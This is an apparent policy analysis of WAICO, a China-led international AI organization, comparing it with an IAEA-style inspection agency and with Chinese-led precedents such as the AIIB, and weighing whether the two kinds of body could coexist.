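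Consensus resolutions can't show whether WAICO shifts its members' positions, because nobody votes against them. Contested votes on AI in which China and other developing countries disagree would be more useful. If WAICO's members moved towards China's position after joining and similar non-members did not, that would indicate that WAICO had influence. Basu doubts that developing countries will adopt China's state-centred approach wholesale, because many also value human rights safeguards and want to work with several powers. Basu's essay appeared in May, before any government had signed WAICO's agreement, but the argument still applies because signing doesn't commit a country such as Brazil to China's views on censorship.

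WAICO's influence is likely to be weakest over frontier developers, which is where an IAEA-style agency would have the clearest advantage. Even governments that negotiate directly with companies have had mixed results. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported in 2025 that companies worldwide had complied unevenly with the safety commitments they made at the 2024 Seoul summit, and that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled theirs. DeepSeek was absent from a second round of Chinese industry commitments, but the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab had published its own plan for reducing risks, along with results from tests of frontier models.

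A WAICO guideline would be one more voluntary commitment of this kind. It would have a demonstrable effect only if Chinese developers published safety results they had previously withheld, or fixed faults that a WAICO test had found. An IAEA-style agency would have an effect if a company redesigned or abandoned a large training run because inspectors would have seen it. Companies make such decisions privately, so the agency might prevent a good deal without being able to prove it.

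### Two Chinese-led precedents

China has founded international organizations before. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), which lends money for projects such as power lines and railways, opened in Beijing in January 2016. It has grown from 57 founding members to at least 100.

The United States opposed the bank and tried to dissuade its allies from joining. China-US Focus recounts that Britain, Germany, France, Australia and South Korea joined anyway because they decided they would have more influence as members than as critics. The United States and Japan stayed out. China-US Focus adds that some American concerns about how the bank is run have since eased.

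The AIIB's record partly supports both its defenders and its critics. American University (2025) says the bank has supported existing multilateral cooperation from the start, and it has financed many projects jointly with the World Bank. It suspended its work in Russia and Belarus after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, which shows that it does not simply favor China's friends. But an opinion article in The Sunday Guardian, an Indian newspaper, argues that China still controls the choice of the bank's leaders and that other members lend it credibility. Canada froze its participation in 2023 after a Canadian executive resigned and accused the Chinese Communist Party of dominating the bank.

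China has more formal control over the AIIB than it will have over WAICO, where it will have one vote like every other member. Votes in the bank depend on contributions. Britain has about 3 per cent and the Netherlands about 1 per cent, according to Forethought, while China has over a quarter, enough to block the most important decisions. The bank still attracted rich countries because it had capital to lend, contracts for their companies to win and lending rules they wanted to influence. WAICO has no comparable fund, so the AIIB's growth is a poor guide to whether Britain or Germany will join.

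The International Organization for Mediation, which helps settle disputes if the parties agree, is a closer match. Thirty-three countries signed its convention in Hong Kong in May 2025, including Indonesia, Pakistan, Serbia, Belarus and Cuba, all of which later signed WAICO's agreement. No G7 country was among the founders. The convention needed only three ratifications and took effect three months after the signing. The organization opened in Hong Kong that October, with only a few more signatories than in May.

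WAICO has so far followed this second pattern, with a similar number of founders, the same low threshold and few rich countries. A quick start proves little, as the mediation body shows. China can open a headquarters within months, but governments still have to bring disputes to it. Because mediation is usually confidential, outsiders may also find it hard to tell how much the body achieves. WAICO's work should be easier to judge, since standards and training programmes leave public records.

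### Could WAICO acquire inspectors later?

Supporters of WAICO can point out that the IAEA also began mainly as a promoter of technology, and that 13 years passed before the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) made broad inspections compulsory for most of its members. WAICO's aims would allow a similar change. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026), the founding agreement includes the aim of ensuring the "healthy, orderly development" of AI. The Council can also create new committees.

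The IAEA started with inspection powers that WAICO lacks. In 1957 its Statute already listed safeguards among its functions and set out how inspectors should report a violation, so the later Non-Proliferation Treaty gave an existing inspectorate much more to inspect. WAICO would need an amended agreement or a separate treaty before it could send inspectors into a data centre.

The politics were also easier for the IAEA. The United States and the Soviet Union both belonged to it and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb, while the treaty let them keep their own. WAICO inspectors would spend most of their time in China, which would have to accept inspections that its main rival would not face. If WAICO kept to the IAEA's timetable, its inspectors would start work in about 2039, which is a long wait at AI's present pace.

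Product testing is a more plausible next step. Blablová notes that studies found some leading Chinese models more susceptible to "jailbreaks" (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions) than comparable Western ones. Ministries that buy these models have good reason to want them tested, and WAICO could run the tests without a new treaty. Like purchasing standards, these tests would not cover a model that a company does not release.

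### Would WAICO draw support away from a stronger agency?

WAICO could weaken a future inspection agency by giving away the benefits the agency would need to offer in return for inspections. If China supplies models and training without that condition, a country such as Zambia has less reason to accept inspectors under a bargain like the NPT's to get the same things from somebody else.

Zambia's absence from an IAEA-style agency would do little harm, since it has no frontier developer, but Malaysia's would be more serious. Eco-Business' *China-led AI bloc could narrow digital divide, expand global influence* lists Malaysia among WAICO's founders, and the American export rules of November 2026 cover its data centres, along with those of Indonesia and Brazil. An agency that tracked chips would need all three countries, and they could demand more for joining if they already had what they wanted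 from WAICO.

Rivalry could also weaken an IAEA-style agency. China might respond to a demand for inspections by saying that it already cooperates through WAICO. Shinan Hao, a scholar at Shanghai International Studies University, told Eco-Business that WAICO could give Chinese firms a "first-mover advantage" in developing markets, but warned that its influence might also "intensify friction". A government that sees WAICO as a way for a competitor to sell its technology will be slower to trust China in a separate agency.

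But there is no stronger agency yet for WAICO to draw support away from, and President Trump's opposition is a much bigger obstacle to creating one than WAICO, a training body in Shanghai. Xinhua also reported after the signing that membership does not affect a country's cooperation with third parties, and Kazakhstan's ties with Washington support this. The worry that WAICO will weaken support for a stronger agency will be easier to assess once governments have to take sides on mandatory testing of frontier models. If most of WAICO's members oppose mandatory testing as a group, the critics will have a strong case.

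### Could the two coexist?

WAICO could provide benefits while a separate agency checked compliance with limits. At least one institute whose views China Policy summarizes thinks cooperation on the worst dangers is possible despite deep differences between WAICO's approach and Washington's. The institute lists joint governance of "extreme high-risk AI", such as models that could help make biological weapons, among six areas where cooperation is feasible.

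Proposals for an IAEA for AI generally expect a single institution both to set and monitor safety standards and to spread the benefits of advanced AI around the world, as the legal publication Lawfare notes. Combining these tasks lets the institution offer governments an incentive to cooperate, as the IAEA does. But staff who depend on a government's goodwill to run a training programme may hesitate to accuse that government of cheating.

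Separate bodies would avoid that conflict and could start at different times. The IAEA's COMPASS programme helps countries build the capacity to run their side of nuclear safeguards, and Xinhua reports that it recently finished its first regular cycle. In the meantime, WAICO could similarly train regulators to keep the records of data centres and test results that an inspector would later need.

With separate bodies, a country could take the benefits and refuse the checks. WAICO's Council could reduce that problem by attaching a condition to its most valuable help, for example by offering time on a shared computing cluster only to members that register their own large data centres. Members would probably resist at first, and China would have to register its data centres too.
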